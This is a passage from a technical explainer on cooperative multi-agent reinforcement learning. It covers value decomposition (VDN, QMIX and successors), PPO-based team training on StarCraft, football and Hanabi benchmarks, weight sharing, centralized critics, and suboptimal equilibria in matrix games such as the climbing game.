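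The method doesn't guarantee such a tidy result. Sunehag and colleagues don't require a utility to be the value of any specific reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) likewise point out in *QMIX* that a utility is not, strictly speaking, a value function, since by itself it doesn't estimate an expected return. If we add 100 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtract 100 from all of agent 2's, the sum, the loss and both agents' choices stay the same.

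### Individual-Global-Max

The agents choose separately, so their separately best actions should together form the best joint action. This condition is Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Bigl(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \; \dots, \; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Bigr)$$

A sum satisfies this condition because each agent's action appears only in its own term. Whatever the others do, an agent maximizes the sum by maximizing its own term.

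IGM also makes it practical to compute the training target $y_k$, which contains a maximum over all joint actions. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions, but under IGM the algorithm only has to compare 100 utilities.

IGM applies to the estimate $Q_{tot}$, not to the team's true expected return. If $Q_{tot}$ is highest for the wrong joint action, IGM ensures that the agents' individual greedy choices combine into that action.

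### QMIX learns how to combine them

Addition can't describe a task in which one agent's effort is worth more when another agent joins in. Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show the consequences. In the first step, agent 1 alone decides which of two games the pair will play. The first game pays 7 whatever they do. The second has these payoffs:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
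| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the additive fit with the smallest squared error gives 6.5 to the best cell, and VDN learned 6.51. VDN ranked the actions within the second game correctly, so its agents would have earned 8 there. But because it valued that outcome at only 6.51, agent 1 chose the first game, which was worth 7.

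QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned the value 8 and chose the second game. It has three parts:

- **Agent networks.** Each takes in the agent's current observation and last action, keeps a memory of earlier ones, and outputs a utility for every action.
- **A mixing network.** This takes the utilities of the chosen actions and outputs $Q_{tot}$. All its weights are zero or positive.
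- **Hypernetworks.** These are small networks that take in the full state and output the weights of the mixing network, so the utilities can combine differently in different states. Taking absolute values keeps the weights from being negative.

With one hidden layer, as in the StarCraft experiments, the mixing network computes

$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}(s)^{\top} f\bigl(W(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}(s)\bigr) + c(s), \qquad W(s) \ge 0, \; \mathbf{w}(s) \ge 0$$

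where $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of utilities and $f$ is an increasing function. The offsets $\mathbf{b}$ and $c$ also depend on the state and can be negative. The state enters only through the hypernetworks because a change in the state may raise or lower the team's prospects, and the rule against negative weights should apply only to the utilities.

QMIX uses the same loss as VDN, but its correction to each utility is proportional to the slope $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i$. If the slope is 2 for one agent and 0.1 for another, the first agent's utility receives 20 times the correction. The hypernetworks thus learn how much each agent's choice matters in each state.

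QMIX uses the state, the hypernetworks and the mixing network only during training, because each agent needs only its own utilities to choose an action.

### Why positive weights are enough

Networks whose weights are never negative and whose inner functions are increasing have a useful property: raising one input can't lower the output. For every agent,

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

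This monotonicity is enough for IGM. Start with any joint action of two agents. Replace agent 1's action with the one that has its highest utility, which can't lower $Q_{tot}$, and then do the same for agent 2:

$$Q_{tot}\bigl(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2)\bigr) \;\le\; Q_{tot}\bigl(\max Q_1, \, Q_2(a_2)\bigr) \;\le\; Q_{tot}\bigl(\max Q_1, \, \max Q_2\bigr)$$

The pair of individually best actions is therefore at least as good as the joint action we started with. The same argument works for $n$ agents, with $n$ replacements. A sum is the special case where every slope is 1.

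Monotonicity isn't necessary for IGM, and it prevents QMIX from representing the team value exactly in many tasks. QMIX can represent any team value in which each agent ranks its own actions the same way whatever its teammates are doing at that moment. If an agent's best action depends on a teammate's simultaneous choice, the ranking changes and QMIX can only approximate the value. Limited observation restricts QMIX further, because an agent that can't distinguish two states has to rank its actions the same way in both.

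### QMIX, VDN and COMA in StarCraft II

In their 2018 paper, Rashid and colleagues compared QMIX with VDN and independent Q-learning in six StarCraft II battles. QMIX performed best, especially in battles with mixed unit types. Agents trained with independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently.

The 2020 paper extended the comparison to the 14 battles of SMAC and added COMA. The table shows win rates, as percentages, for eight of those battles. For the learning methods, each figure is the highest median win rate that five training runs reached near the end of training. Under the scripted rule, the whole team attacked the nearest enemy until that enemy died.

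| Own units against enemy units | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against the same | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings against the same | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
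| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all 14 battles | 31 | 18 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

QMIX's lead over VDN comes mostly from three battles: the colossi, the 27 marines and the 10 mixed units. VDN did as well as QMIX or better in six of the 14 battles. We can't tell from COMA's low scores which method assigns credit better, because COMA learns only from fresh episodes while the other three methods reuse stored ones.

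Rashid and colleagues also examined why QMIX beat VDN. QMIX can learn nonlinear combinations of the agents' values, but in the two battles they analyzed, the trained mixing network was close to a weighted sum at almost every step. A two-layer version that could learn only weighted sums recovered most of QMIX's advantage. A single-layer version did worse, although it can represent exactly the same functions, so the second layer apparently makes the weights easier to learn. Access to the state also helped, since VDN improved when given an extra term that depended only on the state, though it didn't catch up with QMIX.

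SMAC therefore provides little evidence about tasks that need a complicated combination of the agents' values. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that SMAC suits monotonic methods because changing one unit's action for a single step rarely affects the outcome much.

### A game in which the team settles for 0

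The standard example of failure is a one-step game for two agents with three actions each. The team earns 8 if both agents play A, loses 12 if only one does, and gets 0 otherwise. The numbers in brackets are the additive fit that minimizes squared error when the agents try all nine action combinations equally often.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 (−6.22) | −12 (−4.89) | −12 (−4.89) |
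| **Agent 1: B** | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |

The fit for a cell is its row average plus its column average, minus the average of the whole table. This gives −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22 for the best cell and −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56 for the zero cells. The best joint action gets the lowest fitted value, so the agents play B or C and receive 0.

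A VDN agent values A by its average reward over the partner's actions. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, A earns $8p - 12(1-p)$ on average, while B and C earn $-12p$. A is therefore the better choice only if $p$ is more than 3/8, and under random play $p$ is 1/3, slightly too low. As a result, a pair learns to keep playing A if it already does so most of the time, but learns to avoid A if it mostly plays B or C.

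Monotonic mixing can't represent this game either. Agent 1 should prefer A to B when agent 2 plays A, and B to A when agent 2 plays B, but a monotonic mixer allows only one ranking of agent 1's actions, whatever agent 2 plays. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the game to argue that QMIX goes wrong even when it minimizes its loss exactly over all nine combinations. The paper gives a solution that sets the best cell to −12 and gets the other eight right.

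Another monotonic fit has a lower squared error than that solution. It sets the best cell to 8 and the other eight to −6, which gives an error of 8 × 6² = 288 instead of 20² = 400, and it leads both agents to play A. But the difference is small, and changing the payoffs can reverse it. Tao and colleagues change two of the zeros, so that both agents playing B gives a reward of 3 and both playing C gives 5. The best monotonic fit then leads both agents to play C, for a reward of 5 instead of 8.

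In real training, agents also don't try all combinations equally often. They mostly repeat what currently looks best and occasionally pick an action at random. If each agent plays A only 10% of the time, the average squared error is about 21 for the best fit that ranks A first and about 4 for the best fit that ranks it last. A team that has started to avoid A is therefore unlikely to return to it. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained QMIX on a version of the game that pays 12 for the best cell. QMIX learned a value of −12 for that cell and almost exactly 0 for the cells that pay 0.

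### Three ways around the limit

QTRAN learns two estimates, an unrestricted joint value and a sum of the agents' utilities. It applies a penalty when the sum differs from the joint value for the agents' preferred joint action, or falls below it for any other joint action. In theory, QTRAN can handle far more tasks than QMIX, but the penalties are hard to optimize. In the 2020 experiments, QTRAN barely beat independent learners on fairly easy SMAC battles.

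Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem inferior. Rashid and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, the best joint action has the highest $Q_{tot}$ if this weight is small enough.

QPLEX splits the team's value into the value of the state and an advantage, which measures how a joint action compares with the best one. It requires monotonicity only for the advantage, and can in principle represent every value function that satisfies IGM. When Hu and colleagues trained QPLEX on the version of the game that pays 12, its estimates of most payoffs were badly wrong, but its agents still ranked A first.

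### Does the constraint have to be there?

Hu and colleagues let the mixing network have negative weights, so nothing in its design ensures IGM. Their first theoretical result is that if the agents play at random, infinitely many solutions reproduce every payoff exactly, and some of them violate IGM. For example, the mixer could multiply an agent's utility by −1, in which case the estimate of the team's value would be perfect but the agent would rank its worst action first.

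They then argue that the danger disappears when agents mostly play their preferred actions. In their analysis of one-step games, perfect solutions that satisfy IGM are stable. Perfect solutions that violate it are saddle points, which learning escapes because the loss falls in some direction.

The second half of this argument can't be right as it stands. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative. A perfect solution has zero loss, which is the minimum, so it can't be a saddle point, whether or not it satisfies IGM. Learning may still tend toward solutions that satisfy IGM, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

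The unconstrained method and QTRAN both recovered all the payoffs in the game that pays 12 for the best cell, and in a second game where a safe action that pays 10 can draw agents away from the 12. QMIX ended with a payoff of 0 in the first game and 10 in the second. On three hard SMAC battles and three football tasks, the unconstrained method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. On two other SMAC battles, it did about as well as QMIX but learned more slowly.

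The version that did well on these harder tasks added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and a different training target, which uses the value of the joint action the team took next instead of the maximum value. Without IGM, the agents' individually best actions may not give the maximum, so the usual shortcut for calculating it fails. When Hu and colleagues removed the constraint and changed nothing else, the method did very badly in the battle of 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots. Adding either component to ordinary QMIX brought no consistent benefit. The constraint was therefore useful, though it seems other components can replace it.

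### Stable points and repeated rounds

Tao and colleagues ask which joint actions a team can get stuck on. They take the joint action the agents currently prefer, work out the resulting loss, and find the solution that minimizes it. If the agents still prefer the same joint action under that solution, that joint action is a stable point.

The best outcome would be a single stable point at the best joint action, which the team never leaves. Tao and colleagues show that earlier methods fall short of this in different ways:

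- QPLEX can have several stable points, so a team that starts near an inferior one may stay there.
- With Weighted QMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not stable, however little the other errors count. This seems to conflict with the earlier proof, but $Q_{tot}$ can have tied maxima, and the agents' own utilities may pick the wrong one.
- In a related method, ResQ, the best joint action is the only stable point, but the loss has other equally good solutions, so the team can find the best joint action and lose it again.

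Their own method, multi-round value factorization, improves the choice in steps. In the version of the game that pays 8, 3 and 5 along the diagonal, it works like this:

1. The first round fits the ordinary payoffs with a monotonic mixer, and the agents choose the joint action that pays 5.
2. The method subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0. Only the best cell is still positive, at 3. A monotonic mixer can represent this table exactly, so the agents choose the 8.
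3. The method subtracts 8, which leaves only zeros. No joint action improves on the last one, so the team stops and plays it.

The supporting theorem applies when the monotonic mixer is fitted perfectly and there is little enough random exploration. Under those conditions, a joint action with the lowest value in the table is never stable unless all the values are equal. After the subtraction, every joint action that is no better than the current one has the lowest value, so each round has to find a better one. Since there are finitely many joint actions, the team eventually reaches the best one. The proof assumes accurate payoffs, but real training can only estimate them.

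Tao and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated games where agents earn a positive reward only if they all coordinate, and lose heavily if even one deviates. With three agents and five actions each, the method always found the best joint action, while QMIX earned close to the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions each, positive rewards were so rare that the method often missed the best one, though it still did better than the other methods.

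In another test, eight predators hunted prey that at least two of them had to catch together. Every method did well when there was no penalty for a failed solo attempt. When the penalty was 5 points, agents trained with the earlier methods learned not to try and earned about 0, while those trained with the multi-round method kept hunting successfully.

To achieve this performance, the agents need to know what everyone chose in the previous round, and they need a joint value network to judge whether the new choice is better. VDN and QMIX agents need neither when they act. Tao and colleagues note that one can think of the rounds as communication.

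### Where the team objective is stored

With value decomposition, a team can learn to score well without any agent representing the team objective. In the earlier example of the onion carrier and its partner, the carrier's network could give a utility of 1 to the move that brings an onion closer to a pot with room, and 0 to every other move. Its partner's network could do the same for the move that brings a finished soup closer to the counter. A mixing network that takes in the state could then turn these two utilities into a reasonable estimate of future soup deliveries, even though the carrier's utility reflects only whether an onion gets closer to a pot with room.

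QMIX makes this arrangement easier than VDN does. In VDN the utilities have to add up to the team's expected return, so the agents' networks must jointly predict that return. In QMIX the offset $c(s)$ can supply that prediction. If three finished soups are waiting, $c(s)$ can be high, and the carrier's network doesn't need to represent the soups unless they affect what the carrier should do, because the carrier's behavior depends only on how its network ranks its actions.

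The ranking comes from training on the team's return. If carrying onions had stopped leading to soups during training, training would have lowered the carrier's utilities. This correction stops when training ends, and the developers can then discard the mixing network. If the partner later stops serving, the carrier's utilities will change only if its network learned to respond to what the partner does.

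An agent can still represent more than its role requires. Agents often share one set of weights, as they did in the SMAC experiments, and differ only in their observations and a label. The carrier's network would then also contain whatever the server uses to score serving, though the carrier might never use it.

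## Why does PPO trained on the team reward work so well?

COMA and value decomposition are both designed to separate one agent's part in the outcome from everyone else's. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training single agents, has been applied to teams without that separation and has matched or beaten the specialized methods on many of the usual benchmarks.

### The clipped objective

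A plain policy gradient uses each batch of episodes for one small step and then needs fresh ones. PPO takes several steps on the same batch. This saves data, but the policy may drift so far from the one that played those episodes that they become a poor guide. PPO therefore tracks how much more or less likely each recorded action has become:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

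It then maximizes the average of

$$\min\Bigl(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\Bigr)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, and "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action half the time. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the action's probability reaches 0.6, and increasing the probability further gains nothing on this batch. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.4 and is flat below that. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves the gradient that moves it back.

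PPO builds the advantage from the critic's errors $\delta_t$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage uses only the next reward and replaces all later rewards with the critic's estimate. If $\lambda$ is 1, the later estimates cancel out and the advantage is the actual return minus $V_t$.

### Two versions for teams

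Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, distinguish two versions of PPO. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralized critic that receives more information, such as the full state of the game. Neither version needs its critic after training. Some papers, such as *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), also use "IPPO" for agents that each receive an individual reward.

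In both team versions, $r_t$ is the team reward, so every agent's advantage is computed from the same team return. If the critic also gets the same input for every agent, all the advantages are identical. Otherwise the agents have different baselines, but neither version estimates what the return would have been if one agent had acted differently, which COMA's counterfactual baseline does. Some methods for training teams of language models also give every agent the same advantage.

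In the earlier box example, an agent that pushes alone therefore gets the same advantage as the partner that rests. Over many episodes, PPO still learns to favor pushing, because the advantage averages +2.5 for pushing and −2.5 for resting. PPO relies on this averaging, so it needs plenty of data and a policy that doesn't change too much while the data comes in.

### IPPO in StarCraft II

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained IPPO on 16 SMAC battles. It outperformed both QMIX and an early version of MAPPO in three difficult ones. IPPO won 80% of games and MAPPO 0% when 6 zealots fought 24 zerglings, and IPPO won 60% and MAPPO 9% when 6 hydralisks fought 8 zealots.

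Without clipping, IPPO did poorly in all six battles where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this. Lowering the learning rate without clipping didn't produce the same gains, so clipping probably does more than slow learning down. They suggest that it blocks large harmful updates and so protects agents from some of the instability of learning alongside other learners, but they did not measure that instability directly.

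Clipping may matter more in a team because each agent's advantage comes from episodes in which its teammates followed their old policies, but all the agents update at once. If ten agents each make their recorded action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 6.2 times as likely, compared with about 1.6 times if each agent's increase is only 1.05 times.

### The wider test

Yu and colleagues compared both versions of PPO with leading methods on four benchmarks: three tasks from the multi-particle environments, 23 SMAC battles, six Google Research Football scenarios, and the full game of Hanabi. They tuned their own implementations of QMIX and of the centralized-critic method from Lowe and colleagues, searching as many settings as they did for PPO. Each experiment ran on a single desktop machine with one graphics card.

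In the particle tasks, MAPPO did about as well as QMIX, and IPPO was slightly behind in two of the three. These are the median percentages of games won in some of the harder SMAC battles, over six training runs:

| Own units against enemy units | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 84 | 83 | 83 |
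| 10 mixed units against 12 | 91 | 87 | 88 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94 | 70 | 39 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88 | 84 | 9 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100 | 98 | 84 |

PPO used no more data here than QMIX, although researchers had expected it to need far more than methods that store and reuse old episodes. Its results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 34 points for MAPPO in the second battle.

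QMIX scores 84% in the last row, whereas Rashid and colleagues had reported 1% for the same battle. Yu and colleagues retuned QMIX and trained it for up to 10 million steps. Tuning and training can evidently affect results more than the choice of algorithm does.

In football, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts, depending on the scenario, while QMIX scored in 3% to 16%. In this version, every player sees the whole field, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same method. In two-player Hanabi, all the methods averaged about 24 points out of 25. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0, IPPO 20.8 and VDN 21.3.

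### Settings that made the difference

PPO needed different settings from the usual single-agent ones to do this well. Yu and colleagues varied five things in MAPPO, two of which control how far the policies move on each batch. In single-agent robot control, developers commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 parts and make tens of passes over it. On hard tasks, MAPPO did best with five or ten passes, and keeping the batch whole gave the best result in 22 of the 23 SMAC battles. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.2 or higher often led to worse final policies, while 0.05 made learning slower but steadier. Yu and colleagues think that smaller policy changes make learning easier for the other agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give a similar explanation.

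The third factor was batch size. The final policy was poor when the batch was smaller than some critical size, but extra data beyond that size brought little benefit. The fourth was rescaling the critic's targets to a standard range, which never hurt performance and often improved it a lot.

The fifth factor was the critic's input. SMAC provides a global state that omits details such as which actions a particular unit can take. Joining all the agents' observations includes those details but makes the input very long. The best critics received the global state plus the individual agent's observation. The choice of input may partly explain why the early version of MAPPO did so badly against IPPO.

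A unit that dies early still shares in the team's later rewards, and the critic has to predict those rewards from unusual inputs. Performance also improved when the critic received only the unit's label and zeros after its death.

### Where PPO stands now

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) found MAPPO the best choice for robots fetching shelves in a warehouse. In 2025, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that three newer methods beat it there. MAPPO was still among the four most consistent of the 11 algorithms tested. It also trained much faster than QMIX, taking a little over a day on average in Overcooked, compared with three and a half days for QMIX.

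MAPPO also failed completely on some tasks. In the Overcooked kitchen Asymmetric Advantages, it averaged 0.3 points, while MAA2C, a simpler policy-gradient method with a centralized critic but no clipping, averaged 488. MAA2C was about as consistent as MAPPO across the whole benchmark, so clipping can't fully explain why policy gradients succeed on a team reward. The benchmark used default settings for both methods, and more tuning might have changed individual results.

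Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?*, offer another explanation, based on a game with several equally good solutions. Two agents each choose 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 point if they choose differently. If agent 1 chooses 1 with probability $p$ and agent 2 does so with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

The slope of the expected team reward in $p$ is $1-2q$. Once agent 2 favors action 2, agent 1 can raise the reward by favoring action 1, and vice versa, until the pair settles on one solution.

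Fu and colleagues prove that no value decomposition satisfying IGM can represent these payoffs exactly, but a VDN pair that already leans toward one solution can still earn the full reward. Each agent's utilities reflect what its partner usually does, so the pair will rank that solution first.

### Sharing one set of weights

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents also shared one policy network and one critic. To test how much this mattered, Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO on ten SMAC battles with separate networks for each agent. Sharing did better in all ten, although the difference was under 1 percentage point in the two easiest. These are the median percentages of games won in six of the others:

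| Own units against enemy units | SMAC name | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mixed units against 12 | MMM2 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 10m_vs_11m | 96.9 | 78.4 |
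| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | corridor | 100.0 | 82.2 |

In the first two battles, separating the weights cost far more than switching from MAPPO to IPPO did.

One likely reason is that agents sharing a network pool their experience. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) points out that sharing multiplies the effective batch size by the number of matching agents. A network shared by ten units learns from all ten units' experience in every game, while a separate network learns from only one unit's. This could make a big difference for MAPPO, which needs large batches. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) adds that, in theory, sharing can only shrink the set of possible joint policies, which reduces the data needed to choose among them.

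However, pooling doesn't obviously explain the pattern in the table. With separate weights, the ten marines did 18 points worse and the six hydralisks 77 points worse, even though each marine's network lost a larger share of the pooled data. This may be because the battles differ in difficulty.

Sharing weights may also make agents more predictable to one another. Suppose one marine learns to shoot at the weakest enemy in range. If all the marines share weights, the same update makes the others more likely to do so when they see something similar, and their combined fire kills that enemy sooner. With separate networks, each marine would have to learn the habit itself while adapting to teammates that are changing in different ways.

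The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. It separated the critics as well as the policies, so worse value estimates may have caused some of the drop in performance. A useful follow-up would multiply the number of training games for the separate networks by the number of agents. If they still performed much worse than the shared networks, pooled data couldn't fully explain the gap.

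Sharing a policy among agents does not always help. Fu and colleagues tested five football scenarios and found that separate policies did as well as shared ones in all of them, and sometimes better. Perhaps players in football benefit more from having different roles.

Agents that share weights can still behave differently if each agent's input includes a label. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that one policy with labels can reproduce any collection of separate policies. In the game of choosing different numbers, two agents that share weights can earn the full point with labels, but at most half a point on average without them, because $p$ and $q$ are then equal. Such a policy may still be hard to find in training because updates from different agents can interfere with one another. *HyperMARL*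 (2024) tries to reduce this interference.

### What a centralized critic adds

A critic that sees everything might seem able to teach agents to coordinate. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that in theory it gives them the same average push as a local critic does. They assume that both critics have learned exact action values. The local critic's value is then the average of the centralized critic's over everything that the agent can't see:

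$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\bigr]$$

The agent's policy doesn't receive that information either. The centralized critic's values for action $a_i$ with history $h_i$ vary, but over many updates they average to $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, so the expected gradients are equal.

Lyu and colleagues illustrated this with a matrix game in which the best joint action gives the team a reward of 11, but an agent that tries its part alone may bring the team a reward of −30. The centralized critic can learn that the best joint action is worth 11. But agents trained with either type of critic ended up with a reward of 5, while a central controller found the best joint action.

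They also prove that the centralized critic's updates vary at least as much as the local critic's. Suppose one agent picks cereal or pickles and the other picks milk or vodka. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1, and the other combinations give 0. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while a centralized critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink.

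This second result covers methods that use the critic's value for an action in place of the return, so it doesn't carry over directly to PPO. PPO's critic doesn't take the actions as input, and PPO compares the critic's estimates with rewards that the team received. In the breakfast game, IPPO and MAPPO would both subtract the same expected reward of 1 from the reward of 3 or 0, so their updates would vary equally.

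A centralized critic can make PPO's updates less variable. In a card game, the deal might be equally likely to be worth 15 or 25 points to the team, with a player unable to tell which. A local critic, which has only that player's information, predicts 20, so luck alone shifts the advantage by 5 points in either direction. A centralized critic that receives the deal as input can subtract its actual value instead. This fits MAPPO's success in Hanabi, where the critic's input includes the player's own cards, which the player can't see. It doesn't explain why MAPPO's lead over IPPO grew with the number of players, since a player's hidden hand doesn't get bigger when more people play.

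### When the critic knows too much

In the earlier tiger problem, a critic that sees only the state misjudges the value of listening. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the values for agents that listen twice and then open a door. The state-only critic values listening at −18.2, whatever they have heard so far. If both agents have already heard the tiger on the left twice, the correct value is about +17.9. (The paper gives 19.93, but this leaves out the 2 points that listening costs.)

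MAPPO's critic also takes histories as input, as Lyu and colleagues point out, and so avoids this bias. In PPO, a state-only critic would introduce the bias through $V_{t+1}$, which estimates later rewards. Subtracting $V_t$ adds no bias, for the same reason that subtracting COMA's baseline adds none. The bias therefore shrinks as $\lambda$ approaches 1, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$.

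In the 2024 experiments, local and centralized critics performed about equally on most tasks, though local critics did better in the tiger problem and several navigation tasks. Critics given both state and history were the safest choice overall, probably because they are easier to train, although in theory their updates vary the most. A local critic must average over teammates whose behavior keeps changing, while a centralized critic gets more information about those changes.

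State-only critics did best in most of the SMAC battles, apparently because units there rarely need to remember anything. This agrees with the earlier results on memory from Tessera and colleagues, who used IPPO and MAPPO. The bias from a state-only critic is hard to notice on tasks that require so little memory.

Recent comparisons of MAPPO and IPPO are mixed too. In *TABX* (2026), a new battle simulator, both did well in most scenarios, but IPPO did better in three. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources among service centers, MAPPO's average reward was −5.7 and IPPO's was −17.8. MAPPO's service level was only 16% higher, so the practical difference was smaller than the rewards suggest.

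### One optimized object, several agents

When agents share weights $\theta$, PPO's first step on each batch follows one gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \sum_i A_t^i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid h_t^i, i)\Bigr]$$

Training optimizes a team with shared weights as a single object, in the sense that it uses one gradient computed from one reward. That gradient sums contributions from every agent's experience, and each update can change all the agents.

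After training, the developers run a separate copy for each agent. The copies have the same weights, but each has its own observations and memory. Suppose a pot breaks where only one cook can see it. That cook's copy may switch to another pot, but the other copy will keep carrying onions to the broken one unless the weights also let it infer the problem from what its partner does.

The shared weights need not contain a common plan either. Terry and colleagues prove their result by constructing a policy that reads an agent's label and then applies that agent's separate rule. One network could therefore contain both the onion carrier's rule and the server's rule.

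## Does training on one reward find the team's best joint policy?

Training on a team reward usually raises that reward, but it can stop well short of the best joint policy. Suppose two cooks circle a kitchen clockwise, although the layout makes counterclockwise faster. If only one cook turns around, they collide and deliver less soup. Each cook is doing the best it can given what the other does, yet both would do better if they turned around together.

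Game theorists call such a joint policy a Nash equilibrium. If $J$ is the team's expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of agent $i$'s teammates, an equilibrium $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \ge J(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i$$

The team optimum has to beat every other joint policy, including those that change several agents' policies at once.

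Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s on, calls a joint policy at this kind of equilibrium person-by-person optimal. A team optimum is always person-by-person optimal, since otherwise one agent could improve the team's result by changing only its own policy. But *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) notes that a person-by-person optimal policy may not be a team optimum.

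Radner proved in 1962 that in a class of one-shot team problems, a joint policy that no agent can improve alone is also the best one for the team. The team's cost in these problems is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl, so anywhere above the bottom, at least one agent can lower the cost by changing only its own policy. Most tasks in multi-agent reinforcement learning don't have a cost of this shape.

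### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) proposed a small game in which learners move from one joint action to a better one but stop before reaching the best. Two agents choose simultaneously, and the team receives the payoff in the table. Lyu and colleagues later used the same game to compare centralized and local critics.

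| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The team does best when both agents play A. Both playing B is also an equilibrium. If only agent 1 switched from B, it would get −30 or 6, and if only agent 2 switched, it would get −30 or 0.

Claus and Boutilier's agents are independent Q-learners that explore less as time goes on. Starting from random play, they go through these stages:

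1. Against a random partner, agent 1 earns −6.3 on average with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. Agent 2 earns −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both come to prefer C, which pays 5.
2. Now that agent 1 nearly always plays C, agent 2 can earn 6 with B instead of 5 with C. It switches to B.
3. Now that agent 2 nearly always plays B, agent 1 can earn 7 with B instead of 6 with C. It also switches to B.
4. Neither agent can do better by changing alone, so they stay at 7.

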